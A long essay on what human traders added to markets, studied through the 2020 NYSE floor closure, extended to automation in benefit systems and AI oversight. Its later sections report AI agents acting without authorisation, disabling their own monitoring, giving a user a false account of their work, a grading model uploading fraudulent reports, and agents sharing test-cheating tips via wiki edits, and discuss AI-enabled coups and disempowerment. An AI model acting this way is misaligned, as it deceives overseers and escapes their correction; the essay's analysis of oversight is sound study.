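The LULD Plan Operating Committee reports that US shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and that 10,763 of these cases (11.1 per cent), about 43 a day, led to a pause. In the rest, somebody bought or sold the shares at the limit, or cancelled the order, within 15 seconds. That gives a person little time to react, so programs probably dealt with most of them. This may be adequate for a brief shortage of buyers in a small company's shares. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment,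 but it counted these events without testing whether the shares reopened at better prices.

The market-wide halt was not triggered during the selling that followed new US tariffs in April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by about 6 per cent on its worst day. NBC Miami reports that futures on smaller companies briefly reached their overnight limit of 7 per cent before recovering. Brokers have to rehearse the halt with the exchanges at least once a year. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced a test for Saturday 11 April 2026. Such a drill can show that systems stop and restart properly, but it can't show whether anyone would bid for falling shares on a real trading day.

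After a market-wide halt, the NYSE's designated market makers are still responsible for finding a price. They can reopen a share electronically, or by hand if conditions require human judgement, which may take longer than the 15-minute halt. The NYSE's all-electronic sister exchanges use a formula instead. If an auction can't produce a price within set limits, the system widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. This gives buyers more time to arrive, but doesn't require anyone to find out why they are missing.

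Regulators have left more to human discretion in overnight trading, the newest part of the market. US exchanges scheduled it to begin on 6 December 2026, with hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower price band for those hours 20 per cent below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band 20 per cent above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and falls to $48 by 7:45, it can trade between $38.40 and $60 that night.

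Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches a price band overnight. The exchange that lists the share may halt it, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the bands, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends, when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be available. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8 per cent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, so a five-minute pause overnight might attract no new buyers.

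## What happened to markets when the people were removed

Price bands and pauses matter mainly on bad days. One way to find out what people on a trading floor contribute on other days is to send them home and keep the rest of the market running. The NYSE did almost exactly that on 23 March 2020, when it closed its floor because of the pandemic but kept trading electronically. It had never done so before, according to *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020). Earlier closures, such as those after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange.

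### What closed and what carried on

Floor brokers could no longer trade on the floor, but all the designated market makers continued their work remotely (Fortune, 2020). They still had to quote prices, and their programs had already been supplying most of their bids and offers, so their money stayed in the market.

The closure directly affected few orders outside the auctions. In *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, a podcast from the securities industry's trade body SIFMA, Bentsen, Greene and Kolchin (2020) put floor brokers' share at about 5 per cent of trading during the day but 33 per cent of the opening and closing auctions.

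The auctions also became less certain to fill an order. When a market maker ran an auction, every buyer willing to pay more than the auction price and every seller willing to accept less had their orders filled. Otherwise the exchange's computer ran it, and could not set a price more than about 10 per cent from a reference price. Orders it could not fill within that range went back to the customer. Bentsen and colleagues understood that more closing orders were going unfilled than before, though NYSE figures show that market makers, working electronically, still ran the vast majority of auctions in the first week.

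An unfilled order can be expensive for an index fund, which needs to trade at the closing price. If the fund fails to buy $10 million of a company's shares and they open 1 per cent higher the next morning, the fund pays $100,000 more. A study of average spreads would not count this cost.

The exchange brought people back in stages. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. About two dozen market makers followed on 17 June, as Bloomberg Law's *NYSE Will Reopen Trading Floor to Some Market Makers Wednesday* (2020) reported. In its guidance for members, the NYSE (2020) allowed brokers to speak with the market makers but not to gather at the post or bid aloud.

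| Period in 2020 | Floor brokers | Orders available only through them | Market makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 March | On the floor | Available | On the floor |
| 23 March to 25 May | Absent | Unavailable | Remote |
| 26 May to 16 June | A quarter back | Available | Remote |
| From 17 June | Still reduced | Available | Some back, the rest remote |

### Separating the closure from the pandemic

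Spreads were changing daily across the whole market in March 2020, so comparing the NYSE before and after the closure is little help in measuring the closure's effect. Economists instead use difference-in-differences. They measure the change in spreads for shares that lost their trading floor, then subtract the change over the same period for similar shares that never had one.

Suppose the average spread on NYSE shares was 20 basis points before the closure and 14 afterwards, as the panic eased. Someone looking only at the NYSE would conclude that closing the floor had helped. But suppose the spread on similar Nasdaq shares went from 20 basis points to 12. The estimated effect of the closure is then

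(14 − 20) − (12 − 20) = −6 + 8 = 2 basis points.

If the floor had stayed open, NYSE spreads should have fallen to 12 as well, so the closure made them 2 basis points wider.

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hu and Murphy note that they might not have, because many companies listed on the NYSE still faced disrupted supply chains, while Nasdaq lists many technology companies. If this difference alone would have left NYSE spreads 1.5 basis points wider, closing the floor explains only the remaining 0.5 basis points.

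### Wider spreads without the floor

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare NYSE shares with matched Nasdaq shares, and found that closing the floor made trading more expensive and prices less accurate. Spreads rose by 11 per cent relative to the comparison shares, according to Money (2023). Pricing errors increased by 2 to 6 per cent, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a share's price and what the available information justifies, as when a share worth $50 trades at $50.03 until other traders correct the price.

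These effects are small for any one investor. Someone who buys $1 million of a share with a spread of 10 basis points pays about half the spread, or $500, and an 11 per cent increase in the spread adds $55. The total could be large because many people trade NYSE shares, and Roesch told Money that frequent and large traders would bear most of the cost.

The effects were strongest at the opening auction, in the half hour after it and at the closing auction, according to passages from the 2020 version of the study in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. Brogaard and colleagues argue that people matter most at these times because the work is least routine. But floor brokers also did much more of their business in the auctions, so removing them would have had its largest effect there even if they were no more useful per trade than at other times.

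The floor reopened in two stages, which helps to show what it contributed. Brokers returned on 26 May, along with the orders that only they could place, but market makers did not start returning until 17 June. If the floor's value lay in those orders, or in brokers' skill at handling them, that value should have returned in May. If it depended on brokers and market makers meeting, it should have returned only after 17 June, and only for shares whose market maker was back. The NYSE published a daily list of the shares whose market maker was still away.

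Brogaard and colleagues conclude from the reopenings that people talking in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. This fits the pit-noise study, in which the sound of a crowd carried information that prices and trading volume did not. The conclusion also makes the result more than a defence of the brokers' privileges.

However, from 17 June market makers on the floor could also run auctions by hand again, and if one side of a closing auction was far larger than the other at four o'clock, the exchange could again look for traders to take the smaller side. Better prices after that date might have come from this extra control over the auctions. People on the floor also wore masks and kept their distance, which may have limited any exchange of information, so we may learn little from the closure about how much a normal crowd helps.

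### A more reliable forecast of the closing price

Hu and Murphy studied the closing auction and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The auction collects orders during the day and fills them at a single price at four o'clock. From 3:45, the NYSE published the price that the orders received so far would produce and the number of shares that could trade, updating both every five seconds. Investors use these figures to decide whether to take part.

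Most investors had to send their closing orders by 3:50. Customers of floor brokers could use a discretionary order, or D-Order, which the broker could enter, change or cancel until ten seconds before the close. D-Orders made up about a third of the auction's volume, but the published figures left them out until 3:55.

Hu and Murphy first studied large companies between 2011 and 2018. Just before 3:55, the NYSE's published price was on average more than 105 basis points away from the eventual closing price, compared with 10 basis points on Nasdaq. Adding the D-Orders cut the error by about 45 basis points. Adding them also reversed the direction of the imbalance in about one auction in six. An investor who saw more buyers than sellers at 3:52 and offered shares to meet the demand might learn three minutes later that there had been more sellers all along.

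During the closure, D-Orders disappeared and the published figures became much more reliable. The share of the auction's final volume already matched just before 3:55 rose from 56 per cent to 84 per cent. The table shows how the NYSE changed relative to Nasdaq when the floor closed and when the brokers came back.

| Measure | Change at the closure | Change at the reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final volume already matched at 3:55 | +28 percentage points | −29 percentage points |
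| Gap between the published price at 3:55 and the closing price | −124 basis points | +104 basis points |
| Unmatched shares as a percentage of matched shares at 3:55 | −6 percentage points | +17 percentage points |
| Gap between the last price before the auction and the closing price | +4.0 basis points | −1.9 basis points |

The first three rows show a clear improvement that disappeared when the brokers returned. It probably came from the loss of D-Orders, which forced customers to commit earlier, and had little to do with how well brokers judged prices. Unpriced orders sent before 3:50 rose from 50 to 70 per cent of the auction's volume, according to NYSE figures that Hu and Murphy cite. The exchange could have achieved some of this improvement without removing the brokers, by publishing D-Orders sooner or giving everyone the same deadline.

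The reopening also suggests that customers wanted the D-Order at least as much as the broker handling it. With only a quarter of the brokers back, D-Orders made up 19.1 per cent of closing volume on the first day (NYSE, 2020). By 5 June, D-Orders had nearly regained their old share, according to a later NYSE article (2020). The brokers who returned may have been the busiest, but the floor could evidently handle this part of its business without most of its usual staff.

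### Did closing prices get worse?

The studies agree on the result in the last row of the table: closing prices were further from the trades just before them after the floor closed. The NYSE reported the same thing about its own auctions, and Mackintosh, writing for Nasdaq, found that his exchange's lead on a similar measure grew by more than 3 basis points. The exchanges and the academics disagree on whether this change was a deterioration.

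Roesch counts auction quality among the things that got worse. Hu and Murphy point out that a closing price can move away from earlier trades for a good reason, such as news, but a move without one should tend to reverse the next morning. In their earlier data, a 10-cent move in the closing price typically reversed by 6.6 cents overnight on the NYSE, compared with 2.7 cents on Nasdaq. These reversals did not change significantly during the closure, and if anything became weaker. The larger gaps between closing prices and earlier trades also shrank by only about half when the brokers returned, which suggests that something besides the floor's closure was partly responsible.

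In the published version of *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy emphasize the reversals more. They attribute the reversals to large last-minute imbalances, particularly in shares where high brokers' fees may discourage others from competing, and they see the closure as evidence for this explanation.

Hu and Murphy did not set out to test Brogaard and colleagues' finding about spreads during the day, and their results do not contradict it. They suggest that both findings could be true because some market-making firms also have businesses on the floor. The brokers' advantage at the close may partly pay for those firms' duty to quote narrow spreads during the day. Investors who trade at the close would then be subsidising everyone else.

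### The exchanges' own studies

The NYSE had a strong commercial interest in the answer because it competes with Nasdaq for company listings and markets the floor as what sets it apart. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders also earned it between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the exchange's before-and-after comparison showed wider spreads and, in the last half hour of the day, fewer shares available at the best prices. The "before" period ran from 20 February to 20 March, starting just after the market's peak, so it mixes fairly calm days with some of the most volatile on record. It is hard to say which way that biases the result.

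In an article for companies and investors, the NYSE also claimed that its shares had narrower spreads than Nasdaq's, while Mackintosh claimed the reverse. Both could have been right, because they averaged differently. The NYSE weighted every company equally, while Mackintosh gave more weight to the S&P 500 shares that traded more. Suppose an exchange lists one very large company with a spread of 1 basis point and nine small ones with spreads of 20. The plain average is 18.1 basis points, but if the large company accounts for 90 per cent of trading, the weighted average is 2.9. The NYSE complained that five technology giants made up more than 40 per cent of Nasdaq's side of the comparison.

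Mackintosh's figures are more useful for seeing what changed when the floor closed. Just before the closure, spreads were 13 per cent lower on Nasdaq than on the NYSE, and afterwards they were 25 per cent lower. The wider gap is evidence that the floor had helped, although Mackintosh was arguing against the NYSE's model. Around the opening of trading, however, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48 to 38 per cent. His data cover only the first days of the closure, when markets were still in turmoil.

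In its June article, the NYSE cited Brogaard and colleagues' work as independent evidence for the floor. It added that closing prices were closer to those of earlier trades in auctions where floor brokers handled more of the trading. But brokers and their customers choose which auctions to join, and may avoid the ones that look difficult.

### What traders did instead

Customers who had used a broker to conceal a large order needed another method, such as a hidden order, which the matching engine holds without displaying. *COVID-19 and market structure dynamics* (2021) found that hidden orders increased while the floor was shut. Algorithmic trading and fragmentation (the scattering of trades across many venues) both decreased, but the algorithmic traders who stayed appeared to improve the market.

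The same three changes also occurred in the turbulent weeks of the pandemic, when frightened traders had other reasons to hide orders, so they are not clear evidence that software simply took over the brokers' discretion. A hidden order also conceals a seller's intentions from everyone, whereas a broker could tell one trusted person at the post that the seller had more to sell.

The closure lasted only two months, which could bias the results in either direction. The brokers and market makers already knew each other, and their skills had no time to fade, so a permanent closure might do more damage. But customers also had little time to adapt. The NYSE noted that most of them were not using an electronic order, available until four o'clock, that was designed to offset imbalances at the close. With another year of practice, the loss of the brokers might have affected them less.

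### Older comparisons of floors and screens

Earlier studies lacked such an abrupt change, but they cover more kinds of market. Kumar Venkataraman's comparison of Paris and New York found that trading cost 14 basis points more on the automated exchange. He concluded that automated systems might not fully reproduce the benefits of human intermediaries. He could adjust for the differences he measured between French and American companies, but the two countries also differed in their investors, laws and trading habits.

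Comparisons between the NYSE and Nasdaq avoid that problem. *Volatility, Market Structure, and Liquidity* lists several from the 1990s and early 2000s that generally found higher spreads on Nasdaq, though some later results depended on the method of averaging. The earliest comparisons provide little evidence about automation because Nasdaq's dealers were people too, and in the early 1990s they kept spreads wide by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar.

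Bund futures allow a cleaner comparison, because London's pits and Germany's screens traded practically the same contract at the same time. Spreads were generally lower on the screens, which suggests that the Paris result does not hold for every market. Government bond futures are highly standardized, so a human intermediary has less to find out.

*The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, 2004) compared orders sent through the automated system at the American Stock Exchange in New York with orders handled by its floor brokers. It used the realised half-spread, which compares the price a customer got with the middle of the market a little later. This averaged 4.43 basis points for automated orders and minus 3.06 for brokers' orders. The negative figure means that, on average, the brokers' customers bought slightly below the later price or sold slightly above it. On a $100,000 order,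 the difference between the two averages is about $75.

The brokers achieved this by waiting and then trading quickly when a good opportunity appeared. The study compares this to a "smart" limit order, and programs can now imitate the skill. Customers also chose which orders to give a broker, and probably kept the urgent ones for the automated system. The result is good evidence that brokers were worth paying in the early 2000s, but much weaker evidence that they still are.

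Complicated trades were another reason to keep a floor. Gousgounis and Onur (2016) describe traders' objections to the 2015 closure of the Chicago futures pits. Some traders bought one delivery month of Treasury futures and sold another in slightly unequal amounts, which Globex could not readily handle as a single trade. Soybean brokers had a similar complaint about trades that combined beans, meal and oil in unusual proportions. If customers gave up such trades or had to make them in pieces, the bid-ask spread on an ordinary contract would not show it.

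The closest precedent for the 2020 closure is the NYSE's change to its Hybrid Market in 2006, which Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton studied in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* (2011). The exchange switched its stocks over in groups during the winter of 2006 to 2007, so Hendershott and Moulton could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not yet. Spreads widened, which they attribute to adverse selection. Economists had predicted something similar, reasoning that people who meet every day on a floor are reluctant to exploit private information against each other.

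But Hendershott and Moulton also found that prices became less noisy, whereas in 2020 pricing errors grew. The difference may be due to speed. Hybrid reduced the floor's role, but it also made trading much faster, which lets prices absorb news sooner. The 2020 closure didn't change the speed of the matching engine. If speed explains the difference, the gain in accuracy in 2006 came from faster machines, and the exchange might have achieved it without reducing the number of people.

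### Ordinary days and bad days

Nearly all of these studies measure average costs, which can be low even in a market that occasionally fails badly. If an investor trades $1 million of shares on each of 250 days a year, and automation saves 1 basis point each time, the investor saves $100 a day, or $25,000 a year. A single $1 million sale in a crash, at a price 2.5 per cent worse than a floor would have given, would cancel the year's saving.

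Some evidence suggests that people were more valuable on bad days. When prices were volatile, some Bund trading moved towards London's pits, even though the screens were usually cheaper. The NYSE's record in 2010 also suggests this, although the exchange's automatic pauses may explain most of it.

In *Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities* (2016), Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach measured how often the best quotes for a US share moved drastically away from their level earlier in the day. Between 1993 and 2011 this happened to an average of 0.64 per cent of shares a day. The rate was below that average in 2010 and 2011, when computers did most of the trading. After allowing for market conditions, Gao and Mizrach found that these breakdowns had become significantly rarer since Regulation NMS. This is strong evidence against the view that the decline of the floor made share prices generally less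 stable.

A yearly rate of breakdowns can hide a worse kind of failure. Ten breakdowns on each of 250 days produce the same rate as 2,500 on a single afternoon, which market makers would find much harder to absorb. Gao and Mizrach found that breakdowns became more likely when shares moved more closely together and when high-frequency traders were more active. ETFs, which barely existed in 1993, broke down almost twice as often as other shares. The count also can't separate the effect of removing people from the effects of everything else that changed over the 18 years studied, including much cheaper computing.

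The 2020 closure does not show how an all-electronic NYSE would have handled the crash, because most of the fall came while people were still on the floor. All four market-wide trading halts took place in the two weeks before the floor closed on 23 March, and the S&P 500 reached its lowest point of the year that same day. The all-electronic exchange operated during the volatile recovery that followed.

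The exchange ran a smaller test when it sent its market makers home again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) examines auctions that restarted trading after a price band had paused it, where human judgement should help most. After the market makers returned, auction prices were closer to prices over the next two minutes, which the exchange attributed to their oversight and judgement.

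This is hard to accept because the exchange measured the gap between the auction price and later prices as a percentage of the share's trading range for the day. If an auction misses by 50 cents in a share that moves within a $5 range, the error is 10 per cent. If the range widens to $10, the same 50-cent miss becomes an error of 5 per cent, although nobody has done a better job. The market makers returned on 25 January 2021, at the start of the week when small investors drove GameStop's share price up sharply, and the exchange itself noted that volatility rose as they came back.

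## What carries over to processes run by AI

Researchers could measure the effect of closing the NYSE's floor by comparing the exchange with Nasdaq, which had no floor. Most organisations that automate their work have no such comparison. But people in offices also catch errors, sense trouble, restrain misconduct, absorb shocks and hesitate, and some of the work in which they do this is now passing to AI.

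| Function | On a trading floor | In work that AI is taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A clerk phones a customer about an odd order | A benefits officer phones an employer before accusing a claimant of fraud |
| Sensing trouble | Traders hear the pit getting louder | Call-centre staff notice that many customers have the same new complaint |
| Restraining misconduct | Traders refuse to deal with a cheat | An accountant refuses to backdate an invoice |
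| Absorbing shocks | A specialist buys when everyone is selling | An insurer's staff work late to settle claims after a storm |
| Pausing | A broker holds an order while he checks the news | A programmer waits for a colleague before deleting a database |

AI will not necessarily do these things worse. For example, it could probably settle claims after a storm faster than tired staff. But if the AI system failed, the insurer might have nobody left to take over.

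The best evidence concerns the benefits officer's phone call and comes from two government systems. Both applied fixed rules, so they are closer to a matching engine than to a modern AI model.

### Two benefit systems that stopped asking

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. When a claim didn't match the records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer had reason to check, and treated a missing answer as a sign of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with heavy penalties. It had laid off many of its staff and replaced them with the system. Within about a year, its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million.

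The state later reviewed the decisions that MiDAS had made without staff, and Associated Press (2017) reported that 93 per cent were wrong. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which the computer had flagged possible fraud but staff had played some part. The second row of the table comes from the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published about halfway through that review.

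| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which suggests they caught some mistakes. It's hard to say how many, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received the clearer ones. The review also covered only decisions made after the state began using MiDAS, so it provides no error rate for staff working without the system. And the state still wrongly accused nearly half of the people whose cases its staff handled.

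In 72 per cent of the reversals in this second group, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads her wages to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000 of earnings. Anyone who phoned her employer would have learned when she left. But a staff member who looked only at the average would probably have accepted the computer's result.

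According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income. The benefits office had long compared what people told it with tax records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes how compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide more specific pay information. Under Robodebt, the tax figure alone could create a debt, even if neither the person nor the employer had confirmed it. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude,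 cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ.

If an officer needs two hours to check a file, the office needs about 25 full-time staff to check 20,000 files a year, and more than 1,000 to check 20,000 a week. The scheme could grow so large only because the phone calls had stopped.

The commission called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary on the website of APRA, Australia's banking regulator. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging.

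Some of the remaining staff had noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. The government kept averaging incomes for more than two more years. A floor broker who doubted an order could hold it while he checked, but Taylor could only write to people who had the power to stop the scheme. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services", but that would not have helped unless those humans could also stop a notice.

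### What people approve when an AI agent asks

An AI agent is a language model that can act for a user, for instance by running commands on a computer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the requests altogether.

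Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check using a separate AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

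Anthropic's figures also show how often the two overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but 5 per cent of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful when the check had missed something, although the 5 per cent figure comes from only 116 cases.

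Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing at stake, so a programmer working on a real database might have read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

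The same users, however, rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole pieces of work. Someone who has asked for a program knows what it should do and can see when a plan goes wrong, but may have no idea what a particular command should look like. Citigroup's trader likewise clicked past the warnings in 2022 but stopped at the risk screen. This suggests asking people fewer questions and limiting those questions to things they understand.

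In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual users. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge the hardest cases after a long stretch of judging none, much like a market maker whom the exchange keeps for emergencies. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

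### Who noticed OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI publishes a list of cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. The list had 19 cases by mid-October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most took place in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases added that week all took place in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

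In two of the June cases, the agent's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission or was acting ethically, and a colleague reading it at the time might have stopped the work. In one of these cases, another AI model was grading the agent's answers but did not consistently flag the behaviour. Using one model to check another also failed in a case from 6 October, when a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

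Asking the agent may not help either. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that gave its user a false account of what it had done.

Outsiders seem to have noticed one of the largest cases through their ordinary work. Over about two months, OpenAI's agents exchanged tips on cheating in tests by editing DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers later documented more than 15,000 edits. The moderators had no responsibility for overseeing OpenAI. They were tidying their own site, and their role closely resembled the informal oversight that floor traders provided.

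Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on them. Traders in Chicago's pits also had reasons not to report their neighbours, so an organisation cannot assume that a problem will come to light just because staff have seen it. OpenAI has since begun to introduce an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

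The list is a poor guide to how often people notice trouble in time, because a case may never become an incident if an engineer stops the agent before it does anything serious.

### Does a human in the loop preserve anything?

Many organisations respond to these problems by keeping a person in the process, often called the human in the loop, to approve or override the software's output. A well-known weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it doesn't flag.

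Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to events. They missed 41 per cent of the events that the computer failed to report. Students without the computer missed 3 per cent of the same events, although both groups had the same working instruments.

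The legal scholar Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticise oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because an agency can use a faulty system on the grounds that a person is supposedly checking it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before using it, and would then give the public a chance to review the case.

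Michigan's figures support Green's argument, but they don't prove that the staff were useless. If half the decisions are wrong even with staff involved, telling the public that staff are involved is misleading. Removing the staff could still have made things worse, because almost all the decisions the computer made alone were wrong.

The European Union's AI Act includes a rule of the kind Green criticises. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is sensible but probably not enough, since Citigroup's trader knew what a warning box was for and still overrode it.

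Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, it might not apply to a system like Robodebt, because the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging required only division.

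The old Australian process suggests that human review is worthwhile when reviewers have the time, information and authority to change a decision. Officers had a manageable number of files, could obtain information that the computer lacked, and could refuse to raise a debt. An official who has thirty seconds for each case and sees only the computer's summary has none of these advantages. If officials merely click "approve", little of the earlier oversight remains except that a named person is attached to each decision.

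### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a much broader claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
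2. AI will be able to do more and more of what people now do for these institutions, at lower cost.
3. Competition will push institutions to use it, even if their leaders would prefer to keep people.
4. As institutions depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area will also cause losses in others, for example when companies use profits from AI to influence laws.
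5. After a while, people may have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Competition forced the exchanges to close the futures pits, which supports the third step. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same point about employers who would like to keep their staff but have to compete with more automated rivals. It concludes that laws will have to protect human participation in key decisions, because competition would override good intentions.

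Trading provides less support for the first step. Exchanges kept serving investors after the traders left, and often charged them less. Investors were protected by their ability to send orders elsewhere, which did not depend on who worked on the floor. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more worrying where people have no such choice. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies would need its citizens' work less, and those citizens can't easily move to another country.

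Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, disagrees with much of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, he writes, its owners will receive the income, and governments can tax that income. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful rather than everyone to lose power. He thinks a scenario in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

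Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Trading offers some support for this, since removing people also removed what they did badly. Few customers would want to return to the dealers who avoided odd eighths or the specialists who traded ahead of them.

His last reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to fix it. That is fairly true of exchanges, where regulators introduced common trading pauses for shares within about a month of the Flash Crash. But everyone could see that crash on a screen, whereas Robodebt harmed people one at a time and continued for years after staff warned about it. The people who could repair a process may also have left or lost their skills by the time anyone wants to fix it.

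*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. Continued improvement is not guaranteed, because AI companies need courts, electricity and skilled workers for at least part of the process, and badly run institutions might not be able to supply them.

Keeping people in their jobs would not necessarily preserve informal oversight. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI competes on its own. If the assistants pull the joint work away from what the people involved value, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

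Laws might hold the drift back, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people had lost the means to enforce a law themselves, enforcement would depend on either another AI system, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the first system, which is a form of alignment. In both cases people would again depend on how well someone had designed the AI.

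### Staff who can refuse

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on officials to run the government. Somebody planning to seize power illegally has to persuade many of these people, any of whom might refuse or tell others. If AI systems that obey the leader can do the same work, this obstacle disappears. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to attempt such a coup, even in an established democracy.

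A simple calculation shows how numbers protect against a coup. Suppose a plan needs n people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each refuses with probability p independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, each person's independent chance of refusing, is 5 per cent, a plan that needs 20 people has a 36 per cent chance of going ahead, and a plan that needs 100 has a 0.6 per cent chance. Suppose 100 copies of one AI system replace the 100 people, and all the copies react to an order in the same way. If the system refuses such orders 5 per cent of the time, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of going ahead. The replacement removes almost all of the protection, even though each person was very likely to obey.

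Real soldiers do not decide independently, and a leader can often replace one who refuses. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors removed him and the army went in under other commanders. The formula therefore exaggerates the protection people provide, perhaps by a lot, but it still shows why a leader would prefer staff who all behave alike.

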